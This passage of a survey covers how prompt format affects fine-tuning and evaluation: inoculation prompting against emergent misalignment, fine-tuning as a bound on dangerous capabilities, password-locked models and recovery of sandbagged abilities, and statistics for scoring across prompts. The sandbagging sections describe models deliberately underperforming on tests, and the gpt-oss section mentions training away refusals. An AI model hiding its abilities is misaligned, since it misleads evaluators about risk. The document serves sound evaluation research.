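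*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) investigates what these triggers have in common. Its inoculated Qwen2.5 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system message and 48.1% of the time with the system message used in training. Across many other system messages, the misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how closely the model's internal state resembled its state during training. The correlation with text similarity was only 0.67. For the capital-letter behaviour, the correlation was 0.90 with internal similarity and slightly negative with text similarity. A developer with access to the weights could use internal similarity to choose which prompts to test, though the result is only a correlation.

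The size of the problem depends on the model and the data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-32B and found that 3 of 721 answers were misaligned under a harmless message similar to the training one, which matches the low rate in the original experiment. Training GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself reduced misaligned answers under the exact training message from 21.6% to 11.6%, and similar messages produced none. The same change did not help Qwen3-32B.

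*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to an earlier stage of training and used an invented token instead of an ordinary description. Every prompt that contained a cue still raised misalignment, and often even a negated cue did. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tried adding a round of training that taught the model to answer prompts containing the inoculation message as it would without the message. This trains the model to ignore an instruction, so it would be unsuitable for a model that has to follow new ones.

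### Searching for examples that agree

The tweet researcher proposed the more ambitious approach of searching for training examples that show the desired behaviour, differ in as many ways as possible, and still produce similar gradients in the pre-trained model. A general solution handles every example by roughly the same process, so learning it should require roughly the same change to the weights for each example, whereas learning a set of unrelated shortcuts would require different changes. The more ways the examples vary, the harder it should be for a narrow solution to fit them all.

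Averaging strengthens whatever the gradients share. If n gradients have equal length and an average cosine similarity of ρ, their mean keeps a fraction

√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

of that length. For 256 examples this is about 6% when ρ is zero and 32% when ρ is only 0.1. Even slight agreement can therefore dominate a training step.

Agreement is not enough by itself, however. In the two-route example, every tweet with the ordinary instruction calls for a step in the direction (c₁, c₂), so the gradients agree perfectly whichever route is stronger. An inverted example calls for a step in the direction (c₁, −c₂). The cosine similarity between the two is

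(c₁² − c₂²) / (c₁² + c₂²),

which is 0.6 when c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1, and −0.6 when the values are swapped. It is positive exactly when training on ordinary tweets alone would produce a model that follows the inversion. Gradient similarity is therefore informative only between examples that differ in the respect that has to transfer.

A developer who already has correct inverted examples could simply train on them, so the proposed search is worthwhile only if agreement across many known kinds of variation also favours solutions that work for unknown kinds. This may be possible, since string-rewriting models trained on three restricted kinds of rule together could handle unrestricted rules, but that study did not measure gradients.

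The researcher tried to build such a dataset with elementary cellular automata. An automaton of this type is a row of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The procedure had five steps:

1. Fine-tune a model to work out the next row.
2. Change something that was constant in training, such as the length of the row, the symbols for on and off, or the language of the prompt, and sample answers until the model gets one right.
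3. Check that the answer contains a coherent derivation.
4. Add it to the training data and fine-tune a new model.
5. Compare the new model with models trained on other datasets, using a kind of variation that none of them has seen.

The results were underwhelming, and the researcher could not tell whether the method was wrong or the attempt too small. The attempt also tested the proposal only indirectly, because it used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which does not give customers the gradients. The procedure therefore selected examples that a fine-tuned model could produce rather than examples whose gradients agreed. The researcher planned to switch to open-weight models, where anyone can compute the gradients.

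### Predicting transfer before training

A reliable forecast of transfer would let a developer compare many candidate datasets without fine-tuning a model on each. Mehri and Schütze's probe might provide one, but it requires access to the model's internal states and a good guess at the latent structure.

Putting some training examples in the prompt and asking the new question is a simpler way to predict the effect of fine-tuning, but a poor one. Emergent misalignment, for instance, appeared after fine-tuning on bad examples but not when the same kind of examples were in the prompt. In a preliminary project, researchers therefore trained a model to make better predictions. They built 100 datasets of slightly harmful advice, each on a different subject, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. They then trained the original model to predict, from a few examples of one dataset, how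 the copy fine-tuned on it would answer questions on another subject.

After forecasting training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made better forecasts than the untrained model, even for subjects left out of that training. A 0.5-billion-parameter model's forecasts were worse than simple averages. The advice datasets are also an easy case, because a person who saw a few examples could guess that a model trained on bad career advice would give bad financial advice. The researchers wanted to test cases that people could not predict, but they failed to reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Forecasts may help a developer discard weak candidate datasets, but the developer still has to fine-tune on the rest and test the results.

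### Deciding what to vary

The evidence supports a fairly simple procedure.

1. List everything that may differ when people use the model, and mark the differences that change the correct answer. If the developer can convert every input to one format, wording and layout can come off the list.
2. Use labels whose ordinary meaning fits the task, and define them in the instruction. If users will choose their own labels, vary the labels across the training examples and state them each time.
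3. For differences that preserve the answer, rewrite part of the training set, perhaps 10–30% to begin with. For differences that change it, include examples with the changed instruction and the changed answer.
4. Leave at least one whole kind of variation out of training. A developer might train on renamed labels and changed rules, for example, and test on inversions. New paraphrases from the same source as the training prompts are too similar to serve this purpose.
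5. Fine-tune several times on the varied data and on an equally large set with one fixed prompt, and compare them on the kind of variation left out. Include some test prompts that closely resemble the training prompts, since unwanted habits may appear only there.

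## Using a fine-tuned score as a limit on what a model can do

Developers vary their training data to get a model that works well under many prompts, while safety evaluators fine-tune to find out whether anyone could get a model to do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems. A low score under ordinary prompting doesn't rule this out, because the model may refuse, misread the request, or perform below its ability for reasons nobody has noticed. Fine-tuning on good examples removes many of these obstacles, so a model that still does badly afterwards is less likely to have the ability.

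Evaluators usually need a stronger conclusion, because other people can fine-tune too. Anyone can train a model whose weights are public, so the evaluator has to argue that nobody else will get much more out of it at a similar cost. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), by the researcher who later ran the tweet experiment, sets out the usual argument in five steps:

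1. The evaluator chooses a reasonable way to write the task as a prompt.
2. They produce high-quality examples of the task in that format.
3. They fine-tune the model on the examples and measure how well it does.
4. They assume, usually without saying so, that other reasonable formats would have produced models of about the same quality.
5. They conclude that probably nobody else can get much better performance on the task from the same model for much less money.

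The post disputes the assumption about formats, but first gives the case for it. On this view, fine-tuning only has to connect the prompt to a chess ability the model already has, which is a small task in any format that is easy to translate into the others. Improving further then means teaching the model to play better than it already can, which is far harder. Well-run fine-tuning should therefore level off at about the same playing strength whatever the format.

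### The chess experiment

Chess is a convenient test because a program can check every answer. The researcher used about 6,000 games between people, 500 between different levels of the chess program Stockfish, and 300 played by GPT-3.5 models. They picked a random point in each game, from the third turn onwards, and asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat version of GPT-3.5, for the next move.

The prompts came in two layouts. In the first, a single message contained the whole chess game so far in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4". In the second, each move was a separate chat message, with the opponent's moves as user messages and the model's moves as its earlier replies. One version of the second layout also wrote the moves in words, such as "pawn to e4". A person who can read one layout can read the other almost as easily.

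The main measure was the share of moves that broke the rules of chess. The other was regret, which is how much worse Stockfish rated the position after the model's move than after Stockfish's own choice. Regret can be calculated only for legal moves, so to compare models fairly the researcher had to drop every position in which any of them moved illegally. The models often differed most in those positions, so regret shows the differences less clearly.

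Before fine-tuning, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to a little over 25% among prompts that nearly always got an answer in the form of a move. Some changes of wording, such as dropping a request to play at the level of a strong club player, made almost no difference. Repeating the task after the list of moves helped a lot. Adding three sample moves to show the output format made the results much worse, possibly because one of them, "aRxd3#", was incorrect notation for "Raxd3#".

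The researcher then fine-tuned a separate model on each prompt. Wording now made little difference, and the models trained on whole games made illegal moves at similar rates. The split layout was still clearly worse. Regret showed the same pattern, though less clearly.

The five models trained on whole games chose the same move as each other more often than the models in any other group did, which suggests that they had converged on one way of playing. The models trained on split moves had not converged in this way, and they agreed with the fine-tuned whole-game models less often than the untuned model did when it had a whole-game prompt. Training on the split layout seems to have produced a different, weaker way of choosing moves instead of bringing out the way of playing the model already had.

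None of the fine-tuned models did as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Without fine-tuning, it continued the record of an invented world championship game and made illegal moves only about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black. The researcher concluded that either the chat format or the training for chat had made the chat model worse at chess. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between layouts, because the two models had different training and the chat model may have lost the ability.

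Later tests make it more plausible that chat models keep some chess ability that an ordinary prompt does not bring out. Willison (2024) describes experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who got GPT-4o, a newer chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by changing the prompt. The two most helpful changes were adding three examples of positions with good replies and telling the model to repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one. Repeating the moves puts the game in one block, which the model may handle better than the prompt's original layout.

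### Objections to the chess result

Two researchers replied under the post that it claimed too much. Fabien Roger, who had worked on recovering hidden abilities by fine-tuning, suspected that the model had been trained too little. He thought GPT-3.5 had hardly learned to play in the split layout, so it might need many more examples than in the familiar one, though he would have been surprised if it needed a huge number. He also asked how many examples and runs each result was based on, and whether the researcher had searched for good training settings.

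Training models on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples in each layout, with several runs at each size, would largely show whether too little data explains the gap. Even if the gap closed at 10,000, an evaluator who used the split layout and stopped at 1,000 would have reported a limit that someone else could beat with 1,000 examples in the other layout. Too little data may explain the gap, but a fine-tuned score still doesn't establish a limit unless evaluators routinely train on enough examples to close it.

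There is also a way to check whether a format calls for more than elicitation. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model learns from n examples that also helps it on new ones:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n·L.

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before training on that example, and L is the final model's average loss on held-out examples. Suppose a model gives each correct answer a probability of 1/8 just before training on it, a loss of 3 bits, and after all its training gives correct answers to held-out examples a probability of 1/4, a loss of 2 bits. It has absorbed one bit per training example, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 examples.

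According to Donoway and colleagues, if fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has, the amount per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. If the model has to learn something new, the amount may rise first, because examples become more useful once the model has seen most of the pieces. Learning the output format can obscure this pattern early on, so they recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer. A rise in the split layout and a steady fall in the whole-game layout would suggest that the model had to learn something new for the split layout. But the measure describes only one format at a time, so an evaluator could not tell from a steady fall that a better format exists.

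The post used best-of-N fine-tuning, in which the model proposes several moves and trains on the best. Roger suggested that a model that starts out worse may then train on worse moves. Using Stockfish's moves in every format would remove that difference. He also wondered whether OpenAI's service used a LoRA add-on that was too small. Donoway and colleagues report that small add-ons fall behind full fine-tuning once they have to store more than about 0.01–0.1 bits per trainable parameter when eliciting an ability, or more than about 1 bit when teaching one. Customers of the service can't check whether the add-on is too small, but anyone who repeated the experiment on an open model could.

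His broader objection was that chess may be a special case. GPT-3.5 had probably read an enormous number of games in the notation that worked best, so any other layout would put it at an unusual disadvantage. He compared this to GPT-4 seeming less intelligent when it has to write in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. Roger suggested checking the fine-tuning method with a model trained from scratch on a mixture of chess and ordinary text. Such a model could also test the objection about notation if the experimenter controlled how often each notation occurred.

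If he is right, big gaps between formats should be rarer in tasks that have no dominant notation. The objection also gives evaluators a useful rule, which is to start with the format the model probably saw most in pre-training. That format is easy to guess in chess, but the researcher was more worried about tasks such as getting a model to copy itself to another computer and keep running, where nobody knows which format suits the model best.

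The other commenter pointed out that fine-tuning results vary for many reasons unrelated to format, including an unlucky random seed. They still thought it plausible that a serious effort at fine-tuning gets more out of a model than an equally serious effort at prompting, and that this is closer to what people mean when they call fine-tuning an upper limit. That is a reasonable defence of fine-tuning as a method, but it doesn't justify treating the score from one run in one format as a limit, and neither commenter claimed that it did.

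### Models with a known hidden ability

Nobody knows how well GPT-3.5 could have played, so the chess experiment can't show how far each model fell short. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the models without using the password and compared the resulting scores with the score the models get when given the password.

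| Material for fine-tuning | Hidden performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Good examples with long answers (code, mathematics) | Most of it, often from a single example |
| Good examples of multiple-choice answers | Most of it, after a few hundred examples |
| Answers written by a weaker model | Part of it, often far from all |
| No examples, only a mark for each attempt | Most of it for code, much less for mathematics when the model began with very few correct answers |

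Multiple-choice tasks probably need more examples because each answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Good examples from one area, such as one branch of mathematics, usually unlocked the model's abilities in the other areas too, even when each area had its own password.

The poor results with weaker examples matter more for safety testing. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, and say their result makes such a test weaker evidence. Adding more examples of the same quality did not help. The problem will grow as models become more capable than the people who write their training examples. Reinforcement learning avoids it only if the model sometimes succeeds on its own.

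In one variation, Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the password with a difference in how the questions and answers were laid out, so that the model performed well in one layout and badly in the other. Fine-tuning recovered the hidden performance about as well as it had with the password. This result is evidence against a general claim that fine-tuning cannot overcome a bad format.

The two results may be consistent if the models failed for different reasons. A password-locked model can perform the task in either layout, and its training has only taught it to underperform in one of them. GPT-3.5 may never have learned to connect split-up moves well with its knowledge of chess. If so, tests on locked models show that fine-tuning can undo suppression, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar presentations. No experiment has compared the two cases directly.

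Locks of this kind may also be unusually easy to open. In a small artificial task, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it later through fine-tuning. The hidden abilities in the main experiments had also just received special training, so they may have been easier to bring out than hidden abilities that arise naturally.

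In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) used fine-tuning as the standard for judging a newer method of recovering abilities that a model hides by sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. The method adjusts a model's internal state without changing its weights. Across 11 password-locked models, it recovered 94–101% of the gap between the sandbagged and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning does. Because the two methods are quite different, their similar results make it less likely that both are missing some of what the models can do.

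Le and colleagues also found that performance stayed at the low level until the adjustment passed a threshold. So, at least in models locked in this way, a lack of improvement under weak elicitation is not evidence that the model has no hidden ability.

### What developers and evaluators do

Fine-tuning for a specific dangerous ability was still unusual in 2025. A former OpenAI employee wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions fine-tuned in this way, and that there was little public evidence that it had kept the commitment. A commenter who had helped start testing for dangerous abilities in 2022 recalled warning that the tests would be worse than useless unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. He said colleagues had assured him that it would.

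OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss, two models whose weights it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods to stop the larger model from refusing requests, then to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The model could use a web browser for the biology tasks and a coding environment for the cybersecurity tasks.

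The fine-tuned models did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below "High", its label for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach "High". The result contributed to the decision to release the gpt-oss models.

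This is a stronger basis for a limit than the five-step argument, because OpenAI probably had better methods than almost any attacker. To do much better, someone with weaker methods would have to find a format good enough to make up the difference. The models could also reason before answering, which gave them a chance to rewrite an awkward prompt for themselves. Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to raise the score too. One was to ask several copies of the model and take the most common answer, but this did not help on the two biology tests where they tried it. However, using better data, more tools and more computation when answering is not the same as searching over formats.

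The comparison with other companies' models is less reliable. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the worst that the rival open models could do, because they did not fine-tune those models or give them the same tools.

Government evaluators have published more about prompting than about fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, does not include fine-tuning in its list of techniques, which covers careful prompts, outside tools, choosing the best of several answers, and programs that guide a model through a long task or make several copies criticise each other. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved a model as much as five to twenty times more training computation would, so a limit estimated without them could also be badly wrong.

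The closest thing to official advice on searching over formats is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. It recommends changing the wording and formatting of prompts, by hand or with another model's help, and recording the effect of each change. It advises evaluators to try out ideas on a handful of questions, tune the prompt on perhaps 70–80% of the rest, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It describes mixing up the tuning and final questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

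Its advice on elicitation is about prompting an existing model, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. Neither the Network nor the UK institute's list recommends fine-tuning the same model in several formats and comparing the results, which would be the most direct test of the assumption about formats. The Network's three-way split would work for this too. The evaluator would choose the format that scores best on the tuning questions, then report that format's score on the final questions.

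### The best of many formats

A simple calculation shows why the number of people trying matters. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any real model. Suppose that someone could fine-tune a model in every reasonable format, and that the scores would follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The expected best score from n independently chosen formats is then

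50 + 5·eₙ,

where eₙ is the expected largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.16 for five draws and 2.51 for a hundred.

| Formats tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 5 | 55.8 |
| 20 | 59.3 |
| 100 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 |

An evaluator who tries five formats would expect to report a best score of about 56, while a hundred strangers who each try one would expect their best to be about 62.5. If the model becomes dangerous at a score of 60, the evaluator has an 11% chance of seeing a score that high, and the strangers have a 90% chance. The strangers' best format beats the evaluator's best 95% of the time, because each of the 105 formats is equally likely to score highest. The 95% figure holds for any continuous distribution of scores.

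These numbers could overstate the problem. People copy each other's formats, so a hundred attempts may include far fewer than a hundred independent ones. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of a hundred would fall to 58.9. Evaluators also don't choose formats at random. In the sentiment experiments with RoBERTa, the most natural label words gave the highest accuracy, so a sensible first guess may already score well above average.

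Some of the spread between formats may come from chance in which questions were sampled. If each format were tested on its own random sample of 100 questions, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 5 points around a true score of 50. Even if only half the variance came from this kind of chance, the format with the highest measured score, 62.5 on average, would have an expected true score of only about 56. Luck in fine-tuning is different, because a model that turned out well thanks to a lucky seed really is better, and whoever trained it can keep using it.

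The normal distribution also has no upper limit. With a million formats, it predicts a best score of about 74, but no format can raise a model's score above what the model can learn from the examples. In the chess experiment, the differently worded whole-game prompts all had similar scores after fine-tuning, so trying a hundred more would probably have raised the best score very little.

A realistic standard deviation is hard to estimate. The evaluation group Apollo Research cites a 2023 study in which small format changes moved scores by up to 76 percentage points, and an Anthropic post in which changes such as replacing "(A)" with "(1)" moved them by about five points. Both figures come from prompting without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning often narrows such differences. The relevant spread is between models each trained and tested in their own format, and the chess experiment is one of the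 few that measured it for more than answer labels.

Its results look more like two clusters, one for each layout, than a bell curve. The risk then depends on how rare the good cluster is. If half of all reasonable formats belong to it, an evaluator who tries five at random will miss it only 3% of the time. If only 2% do, the evaluator will miss it 90% of the time, while a hundred other people trying one format each have an 87% chance of finding it at least once. Five similar scores are then weak evidence of a limit, especially if the five formats differ only in wording. Evaluators who can do only a few runs should use them to test different layouts.

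## Scoring and reporting results across presentations

Fine-tuning a model in five layouts, or testing one model under twenty paraphrases, produces a list of scores, but a report usually has room for only one or two numbers. The numbers to report depend on what the reader wants to know.

Let Yₖⱼ be 1 if the model answers item j correctly under prompt k, and 0 if it does not. With J items, the score under prompt k is

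Mₖ = (1/J) Σⱼ Yₖⱼ.

| What the reader wants to know | Statistic over the scores Mₖ |
|---|---|
| How well does the model do under a typical prompt? | The average or the median |
| How badly might it do under an unlucky prompt? | A low quantile, such as the 5% quantile, or the minimum |
| How well can it do if someone finds the right prompt? | The maximum, or a high quantile such as 95% |

The 5% quantile is the lowest score x such that at least 5% of the prompts score x or less. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, link it to users who know nothing about writing prompts, and the 95% quantile to expert prompt writers. Instruction sensitivity, S, measures only the spread of the scores, so a report that gives S should also give one of these statistics.

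Scoring models by their best prompt instead of their average across prompts can reverse a ranking. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 16 open models on simple word tasks, with about 240 paraphrased instructions per task. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B had the highest best-prompt score, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15 across all the prompts. A developer who controls the prompt could reasonably pick either model, but a company whose customers write their own prompts should avoid both.

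Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, the maximum multiplied by 1 − (maximum − average). For Falcon this is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. Readers can't recover the maximum or the average from this product, so it is better to report those two separately. The maximum also needs to be measured on items that weren't used to choose the prompt, because part of the best prompt's lead is luck, as in the example of many people each trying one format.

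### Estimating quantiles without running everything

MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, has about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions. Running 100 prompts on all of them takes about 1.4 million answers. If a tester can collect only 200 answers for one subject, each prompt gets two. Every prompt would then score 0%, 50% or 100%, and the quantiles of those scores would be useless.

Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, gets around this by assuming that some prompts are easier than others and some items harder than others, and that these two facts are enough to predict each result:

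P(Yₖⱼ = 1) = σ(θₖ − βⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here θₖ is how favourable prompt k is, and βⱼ is how difficult item j is. Psychologists use the same formula, the Rasch model, to score exams in which different people answer different questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose prompt–item pairs evenly. Each time, take one of the prompts with the fewest answers so far, and pair it with one of the items with the fewest answers.
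2. Run the model on those pairs and fit all the θ and β values by logistic regression.
3. Estimate each prompt's score from its real results on the items it was run on and the predicted probabilities for the rest.
4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the quantiles.

For example, if the model got 15 of 20 items right under one prompt and the formula predicts an average of 70% on the other 180, the estimate is (15 + 126)/200, or 70.5%. PromptEval can also predict θ from features of the prompt, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its meaning, so results for one prompt also inform the estimates for similar ones.

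On MMLU, this method accurately estimated score quantiles across 100 prompts using no more evaluations than running two prompts in full. Estimating the median often took only 200 answers, while extreme quantiles took more. Polo and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true quantiles as the numbers of prompts and items grow, if the formula describes the results correctly.

That condition fails if a tester mixes ordinary and inverted instructions. In the formula, a less favourable prompt lowers the chance of success on every item but keeps the items in the same order of difficulty. But a model that ignores an inverted instruction gets right exactly the items it got wrong before, so the order reverses. PromptEval therefore suits a pool of paraphrases or layouts, and instructions that change the correct answer need separate estimates.

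### How many prompts are enough

Mizrahi and colleagues don't set a minimum. To estimate the average for OpenAI's models cheaply, they gave each item a randomly chosen paraphrase, scored the whole set, and repeated this 20 times. They chose 20 based on their results with the open models. They also found that checking paraphrases by hand made almost no difference to how the models ranked, although 10–16% of the automatic paraphrases were wrong. This is reassuring for comparisons between models, but wrong paraphrases can still shift a single fine-tuned model's score.

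Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, give a way to calculate how many prompts to sample. The tester picks an error margin ε and a risk δ. A sample of n prompts is large enough if the probability that its average score differs by more than ε from the average for all suitable prompts is below δ, and the same holds for the variance. They suggest a margin of 0.01, or one percentage point for the average, and a risk of 10%. To find n, the tester runs a cheap model under 100 prompts, draws many smaller subsets of those results, and finds the smallest size at which nearly all the subsets come within ε of the full result.

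The number of prompts required depended on both the model and the benchmark. The number for Llama-3.1-8B was a safe upper limit for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so a small model can be used to set the number for a larger one. However, the method underestimates the required number when it is a large fraction of 100, because subsets drawn from 100 prompts must approach the average of those 100 as they grow. In one of their three benchmarks, Lior and colleagues also drew a new sample of 1,000 items from about 4,000 for each prompt. At 40% accuracy, this sampling alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, even if wording had no effect.

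A rough formula gives a similar answer for the average without the subsets. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ across prompts, about (1.645·σ/ε)² prompts keep the average within ε nine times out of ten. With a σ of 4 points, a margin of one point requires 44 prompts and a margin of two points requires 11.

Estimating low quantiles takes more prompts. Ten random prompts have only a 40% chance of including at least one from the worst 5%, and it takes 59 prompts to raise that chance to 95%. Someone who has tried ten paraphrases can report the lowest score, but should describe it as the lowest of ten.

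### How much of the sensitivity is real

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that many reports of prompt sensitivity come from poor scoring. A rigid rule may miss a right answer because of its form, and some prompts encourage such forms more than others. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared the usual scoring rules with a model judge (Gemini 2.0 Flash) that checked each response against the correct answer.

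On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the rule compared the probabilities of the answer options. Under this rule, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The reported range with the judge is 0.17, probably a slip for 0.017, because twelve scores with so small a standard deviation can't be more than about 0.025 apart.) The judge made little difference on a mathematics benchmark where the rules already allowed for equivalent expressions.

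The judge also made rankings more consistent across templates. The table covers the same four open models under both methods, and an agreement of 1 means that every template ranks them identically. The last column comes from a separate check in which people judged Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank agreement, scoring rule | Rank agreement, model judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
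|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues have shown that bad scoring can make a model look highly sensitive to the prompt template when it is only slightly sensitive. But their conclusion that sensitivity is largely an artefact is stronger than the last column supports. Even when people did the scoring, the verdict changed with the template on 27% of questions across the six benchmarks and stayed the same on 73%. Average scores can hide these changes, because a template that makes the model get some questions wrong often makes it get others right.

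Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern for single questions in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They reworded the questions themselves, checked that the meaning stayed the same, and turned off random sampling. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, average accuracy usually moved by 0–5 points, but for up to 23% of questions the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict over all the wordings. Some of these changes didn't affect whether the answer was right, because "not attempted" counted as a separate verdict on the factual questions. For example, GPT-3.5's verdict changed on 21.8% of one set, but it got only 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% by majority, so at least 5.9% of the questions must have switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

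Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues found in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) that, for 15–30% of multiple-choice questions, models chose at least two different options across six wordings of the same question.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how paraphrasing a model judge's instructions can change its judgements. When Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of a judging prompt, 36% of them changed the ranking of four chat models. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results from a second judge, but their judges only had to compare a response with a known answer, which is much easier than rating open-ended writing.

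The scoring objection is fairly weak for fine-tuned classifiers because they almost always write one of the permitted labels, as the tweet models did even when they failed the inversion. Scoring can still matter when the differences are small, as in Choi's shopping-search experiment, where the scoring method determined whether S rose or fell. A tester should use the scoring method that matches how the model will be used, and report the share of invalid answers separately.

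### Accessibility profiles

If average scores can stay the same while individual answers change, the natural remedy is to score each question across its wordings first. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) proposes this in a follow-up to the same group's rewording study. It defines the accessibility of a question q, written A_q, as the probability that the model answers q correctly in a randomly chosen wording with the same meaning. In practice, this is the share of tested wordings that the model answers correctly. The accessibility profile lists these values for the whole benchmark, and their average is the model's expected score on a random question in a random wording.

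Two further statistics describe what happens when the model meets k random wordings of the same question:

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A_q)ᵏ, the chance of at least one success,

Reliable@k = average of A_qᵏ, the chance that all k succeed.

An invented example shows how far these can separate two models with the same average.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 60% of questions right in every wording, the rest in none | Every question right in 60% of wordings |
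| Average | 60% | 60% |
| Access@5 | 60% | 99% |
| Reliable@5 | 60% | 8% |

Model B is the better choice if a program can check each answer and ask again in other words, while Model A is better if nobody checks. Real models differ less than these two, but among 118 pairs whose averages were within two points of each other, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the models in opposite orders 53% of the time. Most of these reversals were small, and both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs. In the largest reversal, on MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had almost identical averages, but LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

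Faghih and colleagues also checked that differences in correctness came from wording and not just random sampling. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings of a question disagreed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on one factual benchmark, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. Asking a question five times in the same words therefore tends to overstate how dependable a model is.

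The profile can show changes that an accuracy score does not. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their MMLU accuracy fell by an average of only 3.0 points. But 25% of the questions became more accessible, 32% became less accessible, and the share that the models got right in every wording fell by 10.9 points. None of the 119 model changes in the study was fine-tuning on a narrow task, so the effect of such fine-tuning on a profile is still unknown.

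The share of questions a model answers correctly in every tested wording can fall but never rise as wordings are added, so studies can compare it only if they used the same number. Reliable@k, the chance that a model answers a question correctly in all of k randomly chosen wordings, avoids this problem when k is fixed. For a question with c successes in m wordings, the unbiased estimate is C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from c. With eight successes in ten wordings, Reliable@5 is 56/252, or 22%, whereas raising 0.8 to the fifth power would give 33%. Testing half the questions in two wordings each takes no more model runs than an ordinary evaluation, and it gave the average about as precisely as a normal run gives accuracy on every benchmark except the smallest.

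### Sensitivity beneath the answers

A model might also give the same answer under two prompts for different reasons. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, published in August, try to detect this. They hide words of the question, measure how the log-odds of the correct answer change, and calculate how much each combination of words contributes beyond its parts. For two words, this contribution, or interaction, is

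I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither),

where v is the log-odds with only those words visible. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither does alone. The general formula adds and subtracts v over all the subsets of a set of words in the same way.

Their measure, interaction-based prompt sensitivity (IPS), compares these contributions under two templates that differ only in details such as capital letters and separators. If a combination contributes a under one template and b under the other (after scaling), its change is |a − b| divided by the average of |a| and |b|. IPS is the average change over all combinations that contribute strongly under at least one template. It is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every contribution changes sign.

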